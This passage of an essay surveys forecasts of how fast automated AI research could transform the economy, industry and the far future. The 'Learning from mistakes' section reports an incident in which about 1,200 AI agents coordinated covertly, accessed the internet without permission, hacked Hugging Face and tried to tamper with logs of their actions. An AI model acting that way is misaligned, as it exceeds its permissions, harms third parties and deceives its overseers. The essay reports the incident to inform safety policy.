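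It isn't obvious whom to trust, since people at the companies see unreleased models but may have joined because they already expected AI to be transformative. The sample also wasn't representative. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and they asked participants to recommend others. The 20 who named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI may therefore have been unusually interested in it. Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use. That expectation has held up well so far, because the case for acceleration at Anthropic now depends heavily on models that the public can't use.

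Forecasters were cautious in the same month. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is about right, most of them expected too little acceleration, though one surprise doesn't show that the next few years will bring another.

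### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. The speed of AI's improvement at mathematics changed his mind most.

One objection is that AI has mostly solved problems that people had already posed. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a new theory can be worth more to them than many settled conjectures. An AI company wants whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody knows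 why it works.

His historical example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already worked on attention, its central idea. If important advances often consist of combining known ideas and testing the result, they suit an AI system that is trained on a vast literature and can keep testing combinations without a break.

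This is a good argument that AI research doesn't need a machine with deep theoretical insight. It is less convincing about speed, because a program can check a finished proof for very little money, while a nonstop search for better training methods needs chips that are already scarce for researchers. Claude's record on research decisions supports Patel's case, since a system that wastes fewer experiments can search more widely with the same chips.

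Patel could fairly answer that in 2024 AI could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition, and that two years later it was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But he also expects automated research to produce AI that matches the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, which is a further claim. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that research agents will keep improving benchmark results without making the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. They add that an agent looking only for better benchmark results might find such a breakthrough anyway.

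## How quickly faster AI research could change the physical world

If Patel is right that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon after it takes over AI research, the world will still have the same power stations, hospitals and roads at first. People or machines would still have to make the chips, run the experiments, build the factories and launch the spacecraft that the new experts design. Dick's claim was about whole civilisations, so a jump in machine intelligence would only begin the transition he had in mind.

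### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse tried to estimate how much faster technology in general would advance. The abstract describes a century of progress "over just a few years", but their calculation is for a century of progress in a decade.

They compare the growth of human and AI research effort, measuring AI effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI effort could grow 25-fold a year, because running a system of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year and the compute available for running such systems grew 2.5-fold. That would be a yearly increase of 2,400 per cent, 600 times the human rate.

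If AI's research effort starts out tiny, it can grow at that rate for a while without mattering much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI's effort will catch up with humanity's within a decade or two, and their argument is about the decade after that. In their model, total effort then has to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Growth of 4 per cent a year for a century would multiply human effort by about 50, and doing the same research in a tenth of the time takes at least ten times as many researchers at any moment. Together these require a 500-fold increase, and somewhat more because some researchers will duplicate one another's work.

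They considered two scenarios for the decade after AI catches up:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | No growth | Doubles every year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | Fivefold a year |
| Compute for running AI | Doubles every year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million times as much | 100 trillion times as much |

The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that software doesn't improve itself in a self-sustaining way. In the simple model, this scenario would still bring more than three hundred years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by supposing that a century of progress needs 10,000 times as much research effort instead of about 1,000. Even in the conservative scenario, research effort exceeds that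 requirement a thousandfold, so the AI trends could slow considerably without invalidating the estimate.

The allowance for experiments is much less reliable because it is a guess. If thinking can't replace experiments beyond some point, then ten million times as much thinking may achieve little more than ten thousand times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could learn more from existing data, use simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiments. People could also build more laboratories. These points are sensible, but they don't establish how large the allowance should be.

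The estimate also averages over all fields. The paper says that a century's worth of progress could happen with none at all in medicine or high-energy physics, provided that subjects such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced far enough. That seems more believable after AI's recent successes in mathematics than it did in 2025. But averaging also makes the estimate less informative about the physical world, since a century's worth of mathematical progress in a decade would not in itself produce any new power stations.

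### Better chips and more chips

Chips are the first physical things that AI would want more of. If software improvements run out, an AI company can still design better chips, or persuade someone to build more factories for the existing ones. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of these feedback loops could keep progress accelerating by itself:

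| What AI improves | What each round has to wait for | Chance that this loop is enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | About 50% |
| Chip technology | New designs and new manufacturing equipment | About 65% |
| Chip production | New factories and power supplies | About 80% |

The slower loops are more likely to succeed because diminishing returns threaten them less than the fast loop. A second chip factory built to the same plan makes as many chips as the first and requires no new ideas. Chip technology does need new ideas, but each doubling of research effort has historically coincided with about five doublings of chip capacity.

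The loops also reinforce one another, and in the framework of Cunningham and colleagues their strengths add up. Suppose sustained acceleration requires a total above 1 and the software loop contributes only 0.8. Software progress alone would slow down, but a hardware loop that contributed another 0.3 would restart the acceleration, at a pace that depends partly on how fast factories can make chips.

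*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the whole economy. Its model has a technological feedback loop, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

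Using estimates of those returns from past research, they found that AI would need to do only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector to bring on explosive growth. Doing 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. According to their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

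The 13 per cent threshold applies to every sector at once, including construction, farming and nursing, so the fact that AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August with only high-level supervision doesn't mean we have reached it. Growth only starts to accelerate at the threshold, and Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above it might take many decades to reach the infinity in their equations. In a more dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, and the economy reaches that infinity within six years.

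All these figures assume that the tasks people still do can't hold back the rest of the economy very much, or, in the terms used earlier for researchers and chips, that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. The six-year result comes from what they call a back-of-the-envelope calibration, which leaves out bottlenecks. But they also show that explosive growth can happen with bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

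### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes what could follow an acceleration in AI research. First, AI tells human workers what to do and how, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. With roughly present-day technology, a system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, they suggest, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

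The yearly doubling has the best support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated it from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The calculation goes like this:

1. Start with the physical inputs that each industry needs, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium.
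2. Replace human workers with robots and chips, and count these as further products that the economy has to make.
3. Put everything produced back into making more machines, materials and factories.
4. Work out the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann.

With 2017 production methods, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction time. The cost of the robots hardly affects this result, even if it is ten times higher than expected. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in a thousand hours, or six weeks of continuous work. If people consumed half of what the economy produced, output would still double every 20 months.

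This argument is much less speculative than one about superintelligence, since it needs no new science and no runaway improvement in AI. It does need AI that can control machinery as well as people can, and Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI. Another limitation is that input-output tables record what an industry buys once it is operating, not how long an aluminium company waited for planning permission or how often its first design failed.

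The economy also doesn't start with the right machines. In Binder's simulation of the changeover, total output takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and two to double again. Denain and Rivière studied the early stage in more detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). They estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 570,000 robotic arms. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about half a million humanoids a year.

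They then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Three years later, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if the supply of reducers expanded aggressively. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. These figures assume that human engineers and managers run everything, and they leave out any help from robots in building more robots.

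Even ten million robots a year is small next to the billions of people who do physical work. If production then doubled every year, the world would make another billion robots in about six years. If it doubled every three years, that would take about fourteen. The change could still be complete within a couple of decades, but not within the months that a software-driven explosion might take.

I find the claim about AI-directed workers harder to believe. Denain and Rivière collected cases of sudden wartime demand for a product. Growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, which would give a tenfold increase in a little over two years. But that was one product, and car factories switched from their normal work to making weapons. Moving resources around couldn't produce a tenfold rise in everything at once. Even with massive government funding, synthetic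 rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation for research appeared earlier, is the best-known critic of the idea that AI would cause explosive economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his point that we have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The American economy grew by about 2 per cent a year over that period.

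Jones explains this with weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and no improvement to its other parts would have made up for that. If production works in a similar way, extra computing power soon stops helping because something else is in short supply. Suppose computing makes up 2 per cent of the economy and its quantity rises a hundred-millionfold. With σ at 1, as in the simpler model of Davidson and colleagues, output rises by about 45 per cent. With σ at 0.5, it rises by only about 2 per cent, even if the amount of computing is infinite.

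Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation contributes to growth mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the work that people still do takes up a growing share of the economy, which slows overall growth. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti suggest that output might be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

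The same paper includes a much faster scenario, in which machines improve everywhere as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth then reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Even at 13 per cent a year, an economy doubles in less than six years. Weak links evidently don't rule out growth faster than any in the historical record. Much of the dispute is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks.

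Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate until the vast majority of weak links have gone. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman at programming but mediocre at everything else could help somebody hack the financial system, even though it couldn't make us all rich.

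Binder replies to economists like Jones that he isn't forecasting GDP. Services like haircuts and childcare may take up most of people's spending, which would hold down GDP growth even while the output of steel, solar panels and robots doubled every year, because making machines doesn't depend on those services. This seems right to me, and it means that the two sides could be describing the same future. A weak link within the machine-making industries themselves would be a stronger objection to Binder, such as a part that robots can't make or a job they can't do. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works only if those workers can learn the remaining task and live where it needs to be done.

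### Permission, habit and trust

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for expecting the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them, which is slow. Electricity is one of their examples. Factories took about forty years to gain much from it because owners had to rearrange their buildings and working methods around many small motors instead of one big steam engine, and better motors wouldn't have sped that up much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

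The example applies best to AI that has to fit into an existing hospital, court or electricity grid. It applies less well to a new factory that machines design and run from the start, because there are no habits to change. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, since an employer can give them a job without rebuilding the workplace. Machine-run industry might therefore grow very quickly on empty land while the nearest town's planning office changed little.

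Planning permission might well determine whether the industry gets built, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI can do research as well and as cheaply as people, regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an older review of nine objections to explosive growth, judged most of them unlikely to be decisive but listed the strength of regulation among the main open questions. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

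Binder doubts that regulation could stop the process altogether, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. A state that banned it would lose the investment to its neighbors, and a country that allowed it would become vastly richer than its rivals within a few years. This argument, like Dick's similar answer to moral objections, supports a forecast of eventual change much better than a forecast of change by the mid-2030s. On the evidence so far, it looks possible for industry to become mostly automated within a decade or two of human-level AI if governments allow it. A transition within a few months does not look possible unless self-copying machines far smaller and faster than today's factories turn out to work.

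### Leaving the Earth

If energy production doubled every year, it would soon outgrow the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people now produce energy equivalent to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If fusion plants produced half as much power as that sunlight, their waste heat would warm the Earth by tens of degrees. Reaching that level from today's would take a little over twelve doublings. Using the Sun's whole output, most of which misses the Earth, would take about 32 more.

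Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out what a civilisation might do with that much energy in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They imagined machines that mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors power more mining, which provides more collectors, and after about 31 years the whole planet has gone. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy within reach. How many galaxies that is depends on the speed of the probes, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast to catch:

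| Speed of the probes | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.1 billion |

Nobody has built a self-copying probe, let alone one that could brake from such speeds and start a civilisation from raw materials. The study suggests that known physics allows the project, but it doesn't show that anyone will carry it out. Still, the preparation would take only a few decades.

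The speed of light limits how quickly a civilisation can spread through space, however intelligent it becomes. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would need 125,000 years to cross it, and about three million to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. More intelligent engineers might design a faster probe, but it would save at most a fifth of that time. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, and the smallest stars will last for trillions. Stapledon's time scale therefore remains the right one for a civilisation's spread through space, even if its intelligence changed completely in a decade and it launched every probe within the next fifty years.

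Distance would also make change uneven across the galaxy. If a discovery near the centre transformed machine intelligence, people at the edge couldn't hear about it for roughly 50,000 years. By then they might have made the same discovery themselves, or a quite different one.

### A million years before lunch

The durations so far are in calendar time, and would seem longer to a machine that thinks faster than we do. In *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom*, Sandberg (2019) reviewed the limits and consequences of this "time compression". He found that computers are still far from the physical limits on calculation speed, but that communication has much less room to speed up because signals already travel at close to the speed of light.

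The table shows how long some delays would seem to minds that thought a thousand or a million times as fast as ours:

| Delay | Calendar time | At 1,000 times our speed | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal to the Moon and back | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Building a robot factory | 9 months | 750 years | 750,000 years |
| A long medical trial | 5 years | 5,000 years | 5 million years |
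| Light crossing the galaxy | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 100 billion years |

Nobody knows whether minds like ours could run a million times as fast. If they could, they would experience a billion years in a thousand calendar years. A society of such minds could have a history as long as any in Stapledon's novels before the stars had moved much, and might experience a transition that looked instantaneous from outside as lasting a geological age.

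Most of that history would have to happen in a small space. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see. For a mind a million times as fast, the equivalent is a fifth of a millionth of a second, in which light travels 60 metres. To stay as well coordinated as ours, such a mind would have to fit inside a building. A message to the Moon would seem to it to take about two weeks to arrive.

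Extra thinking time also does not necessarily bring extra knowledge. A fast mind waiting what feels like a million years for the result of a medical trial could consider every possible outcome, but could not find out which one is true. Sandberg makes the related point that quick decisions may be no better than slow ones if they rest on little data. He also worries that when fast and slow processes have to work together, people can lose control of things that change faster than they can follow.

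MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change happening in a decade, while people think and act no faster than they do now. It would be as though everyone had lived through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision made in twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

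## How a fast transition changes reasoning about the far future

A hurried decision does less damage if somebody can correct it later, and people who think about the far future usually assume that somebody can. If intelligence changes only over millions of years, they can reasonably suppose that:

- the effects of present choices will fade
- later generations will be better placed to decide the most important questions
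- a civilisation that collapses can try again
- institutions can learn by trial and error
- biology will shape whoever comes after us

A fast transition to machine intelligence threatens all five assumptions, some much more than others.

### Effects that fade and effects that last

Suppose that something we do today benefits the world, and that the benefit then shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. How much remains depends heavily on that percentage:

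| Yearly loss | Left after 1,000 years | After a million years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 37% | Practically nothing |
| 0.0000001% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

If the benefit fades by 1 per cent a year, its total over all future time is about 100 times its first-year value. If it fades by 0.0001 per cent a year, the total is a million times that value. Even a small chance of very slow fading can therefore account for most of the expected benefit. With a 99 per cent chance of the faster rate and a 1 per cent chance of the slower one, about 99 per cent of the expected benefit comes from the slower rate.

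The effects of political choices have mostly faded because people die, their successors want different things, and rivals or accidents overturn what they built. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* concludes that advanced technology could remove most of these causes of change. For example, people who existed as software wouldn't have to age, and a government that controlled the computers they ran on could monitor everything they did.

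Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could keep a society's values stable for an extremely long time. By their definition, a feature of society is locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has gone. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill summarises their main mechanism by imagining a single world power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever:

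1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the system the means to do so, for instance by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

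He compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

Copying is a strong defence against accidents. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and someone compares them every year and replaces any that disagree with the majority. The majority fails only if at least six copies become corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 5 in 10^16 per year, or less than one in a million over a billion years. But this assumes that the copies fail independently, and a flaw in the original would be in all eleven. Even perfectly preserved copies of Madison and Hamilton might also make surprising judgments, because they would have to rule on technologies they had never imagined.

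Rulers wouldn't need permanent control at the start. They might secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It takes 27 such periods to cover a billion years, and the rulers' chances depend on how quickly their grip improves:

| Chance of losing power | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|
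| 10% in every decade | Practically zero |
| 10% in every period | 6% |
| 1% in every period | 76% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | 81% |

The essay gives reasons why control could improve like this, but no regime has come close to achieving it. MacAskill's best historical example is the founders of the United States, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years.

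Karnofsky responds to the objection that history has been too turbulent for lock-in, a lasting stable state, to be likely. He points out that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. The analogy shows that a turbulent past is compatible with a stable future, but not that history will settle as the ball does. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other cause of change. That competition might end if one power won outright, if the major powers divided up the galaxy, or if star systems proved easier to defend than to attack, but none of these is assured. He says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in, and that most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it.

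A fast transition makes lock-in more likely mainly by magnifying leads. If technology advanced ten times as fast as now, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. That is a large advantage, but the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and didn't take over the world. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months might be worth several centuries of progress, which would require technology to advance roughly a thousand times as fast as now.

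People may also be unable to predict whether a lasting effect will be good. Two rival constitutions might each survive for a billion years, and people today might have no idea which would turn out better. MacAskill has a stronger case for expecting global dictatorship to be particularly bad, because the people who seize such power are more likely to be cruel and would never have to listen to opposing views. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. This is only a personal judgement, but the possibility of lasting effects seems too serious to assume that the effects of present choices will fade.

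### Which decisions can wait

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what sort of future would be best, before doing anything important that it couldn't undo. On a Stapledonian time scale, humanity would lose little by waiting, since ten thousand years of reflection would take up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion years.

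A plan to reflect before acting works only if powerful people hold off too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions can't wait, even if we later build a superintelligence that reliably does what people want. For instance, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A wiser system built later couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

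Some opportunities also expire once the race to superintelligence is won. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. That gives both a reason to promise to share while neither knows who will win, but the winner will no longer have that reason afterwards. Other steps, such as negotiating treaties and replacing leaders, may take years however clever the available advisers are.

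| Decision | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which new drugs to look for by hand | Mostly | AI may soon do the search far better |
| How to govern nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late in the transition |
| Whether to send probes to other stars | Yes, if everyone agrees to hold off | Otherwise the first to arrive may keep what they claim |
| How countries share the gains from AI | No | The winner will have little reason to share |
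| Who controls the most powerful AI | No | Those in control could prevent later changes |

One reply is that AI could speed up the reflection too, by thinking much faster than we do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might eventually outperform people even at philosophy and ethics, and could discuss a difficult question for as long as anyone wanted. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. That is encouraging, although such a system could presumably also persuade people of things that are false.

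Faster thinking keeps much of Ord's proposal feasible, because most of the philosophy could happen quickly. It helps less with what must happen at human speed. People need time to understand and discuss an argument, and sometimes they have to live under a new arrangement to find out what it is like. If the reflection produced an argument that nobody could follow, people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI that made it. Politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty and might choose flattering AI systems for the same reason.

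Ord's idea therefore works best in a fast transition if people apply it selectively. An agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System for fifty years would preserve an enormous range of options, perhaps with almost no loss. But nobody could postpone deciding who controls a superintelligence that already exists.

### Second chances

Stapledon's Fourteenth Men get one chance after another. A real civilisation that collapsed might get another chance too, and so might life on Earth if humanity died out. If most other mammals survived us, MacAskill puts the probability that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent. If none did, he puts the probability that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at about 50 per cent.

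If both figures are exactly 50 per cent, our region would remain empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less to the very long-term future than a calculation that ignores replacements implies, if the replacements would be as good as we are. Both figures are guesses, and the first may be too optimistic, since animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years and only one species has built a technological civilisation.

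If a volcano or a plague wiped us out, another species might eventually build a civilisation. AI could remove that second chance, because machines that displaced us would probably keep using the planet and might spread to other stars. MacAskill points out that the case for preventing such a takeover therefore depends on thinking the machines' civilisation would be worse than ours. It isn't enough to think that some civilisation is better than none.

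After an ordinary collapse during the transition, survivors might recover faster than earlier societies could, because they could store trained AI systems and copy them. They would still need chips and electricity, which depend on long and fragile supply chains. Trying again is therefore a reasonable hope after many disasters, but not after one in which somebody else remains in charge.

### Learning from mistakes

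In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slow institutions can do well when the world also changes slowly. A legislature that revises a law every five years gets twenty chances a century to improve it. If a century's worth of technological change arrived in a decade, the legislature would get only two.

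People are already learning from mistakes with AI. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents were supposed to complete computer-security tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of model behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

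People can learn from mistakes like these by investigating them and changing how they test the next system. They can't do this if much more capable systems arrive before the investigation is finished, or if the first very serious mistake is one that nobody can recover from.

The problem is worse in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where a virus spreads by itself but a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time. Trial and error could therefore still work reasonably well for software long after it had become too slow for engineered diseases.

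AI could also make institutions faster. It might check draft laws for loopholes or predict the effects of a policy, which would help legislators avoid some errors. But governments would have to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to everybody else.

### Successors by design

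Natural selection gave us our bodies and many of our wishes. Parents can influence what their children want, but they can't choose it exactly. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will be able to choose their preferences.

A dictator wouldn't need secret police if every citizen had been built to approve of the regime. A free society could make a subtler mistake by building each new generation to share its current moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors who agree with us could end it. Later generations would then be poor judges of our choices, because we would have chosen their views.

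The first designers may be companies with products to sell. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some customers to want companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies also have a reason to build systems that like serving people and deny having any interests of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to farmed chickens, which people have bred to grow as fast as possible regardless of what the chickens would prefer. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has experiences, and giving every one a vote would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

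Selection could continue among digital beings. If they compete for resources and copy themselves, those that work hardest and fight best may become the most common. Karnofsky thinks this could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except pursue resources. This evolution wouldn't require genes, and it could take years instead of millions of years.

Some continuity with us is still likely. Today's language models learn from human writing, so their successors could inherit much of our culture. How long it lasts depends on what later designers keep.

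### Choosing the pace

People can influence how fast this happens, since companies decide when to train new systems and governments can restrict them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

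Such a wait would lengthen the generation time of the feedback loop. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, a millionfold improvement takes just under four years. A 90-day wait after every doubling would increase that to almost nine years. If the wait applied only after each tenfold improvement, it would add about a year and a quarter. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "much stronger" model. The delay would be shorter if older models kept working on the next one during the wait.

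Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular AI research in data centres. They also want tools for verifying international agreements, because a company or country that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same. These measures would have to be ready before an intelligence explosion began.

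MacAskill and Moorhouse offer less direct methods. A country with a large lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. Other countries might agree to let it keep that lead if it could credibly promise to share the benefits. They also suggest starting the explosion sooner. If developers improved algorithms now, there would be less room for a sudden leap in software later. This could reduce the peak speed, but it would leave less time to prepare before rapid progress began.

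Slowing AI development has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because of its benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ten-year delay is negligible on a Stapledonian time scale, but it matters to someone who needs a treatment next year.

Another question is who would decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei's proposal for legislation partly answers this objection, although a company can benefit from laws it helps to shape. Government control is also risky, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government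 slow every company except a favoured one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's approach is far too weak. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry and encourage its rivals to copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz doubts that the influence on rivals is worth the added speed, since he considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate. But he agrees that federal rules should leave states free to go further and that companies should remain liable for harm.

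Laws and agreements can change the pace of the transition, so a forecast that it will take two years is partly a forecast about politics. Economists can estimate how fast automated research would go if nobody intervened, but to predict a date they also have to guess what governments and companies will do. An alarming enough forecast might itself cause governments and companies to slow down.

### Would lasting safety follow?

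Some people justify great efforts to prevent catastrophe by arguing that we are in a brief dangerous period, and that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it survives. David Thorstad, who also doubts that intelligence will grow explosively, challenged this idea in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He pointed out that if every century is very dangerous, surviving this one is worth less than it seems, because we will probably go extinct in a later one.

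In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r)/r

If the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries of value. Removing this century's risk completely raises that to five. The gain is one century of value for any value of r.

The answer changes if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period:

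| Length of dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | No safe period | 1 century's worth |
| 1 century | 1% | 20 |
| 1 century | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| 10 centuries | 0.01% | About 270 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01% | About 30 |

The enormous gains require a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. Thorstad examined several reasons to expect this, including greater wealth, greater wisdom and settlements on other planets, and found them unconvincing.

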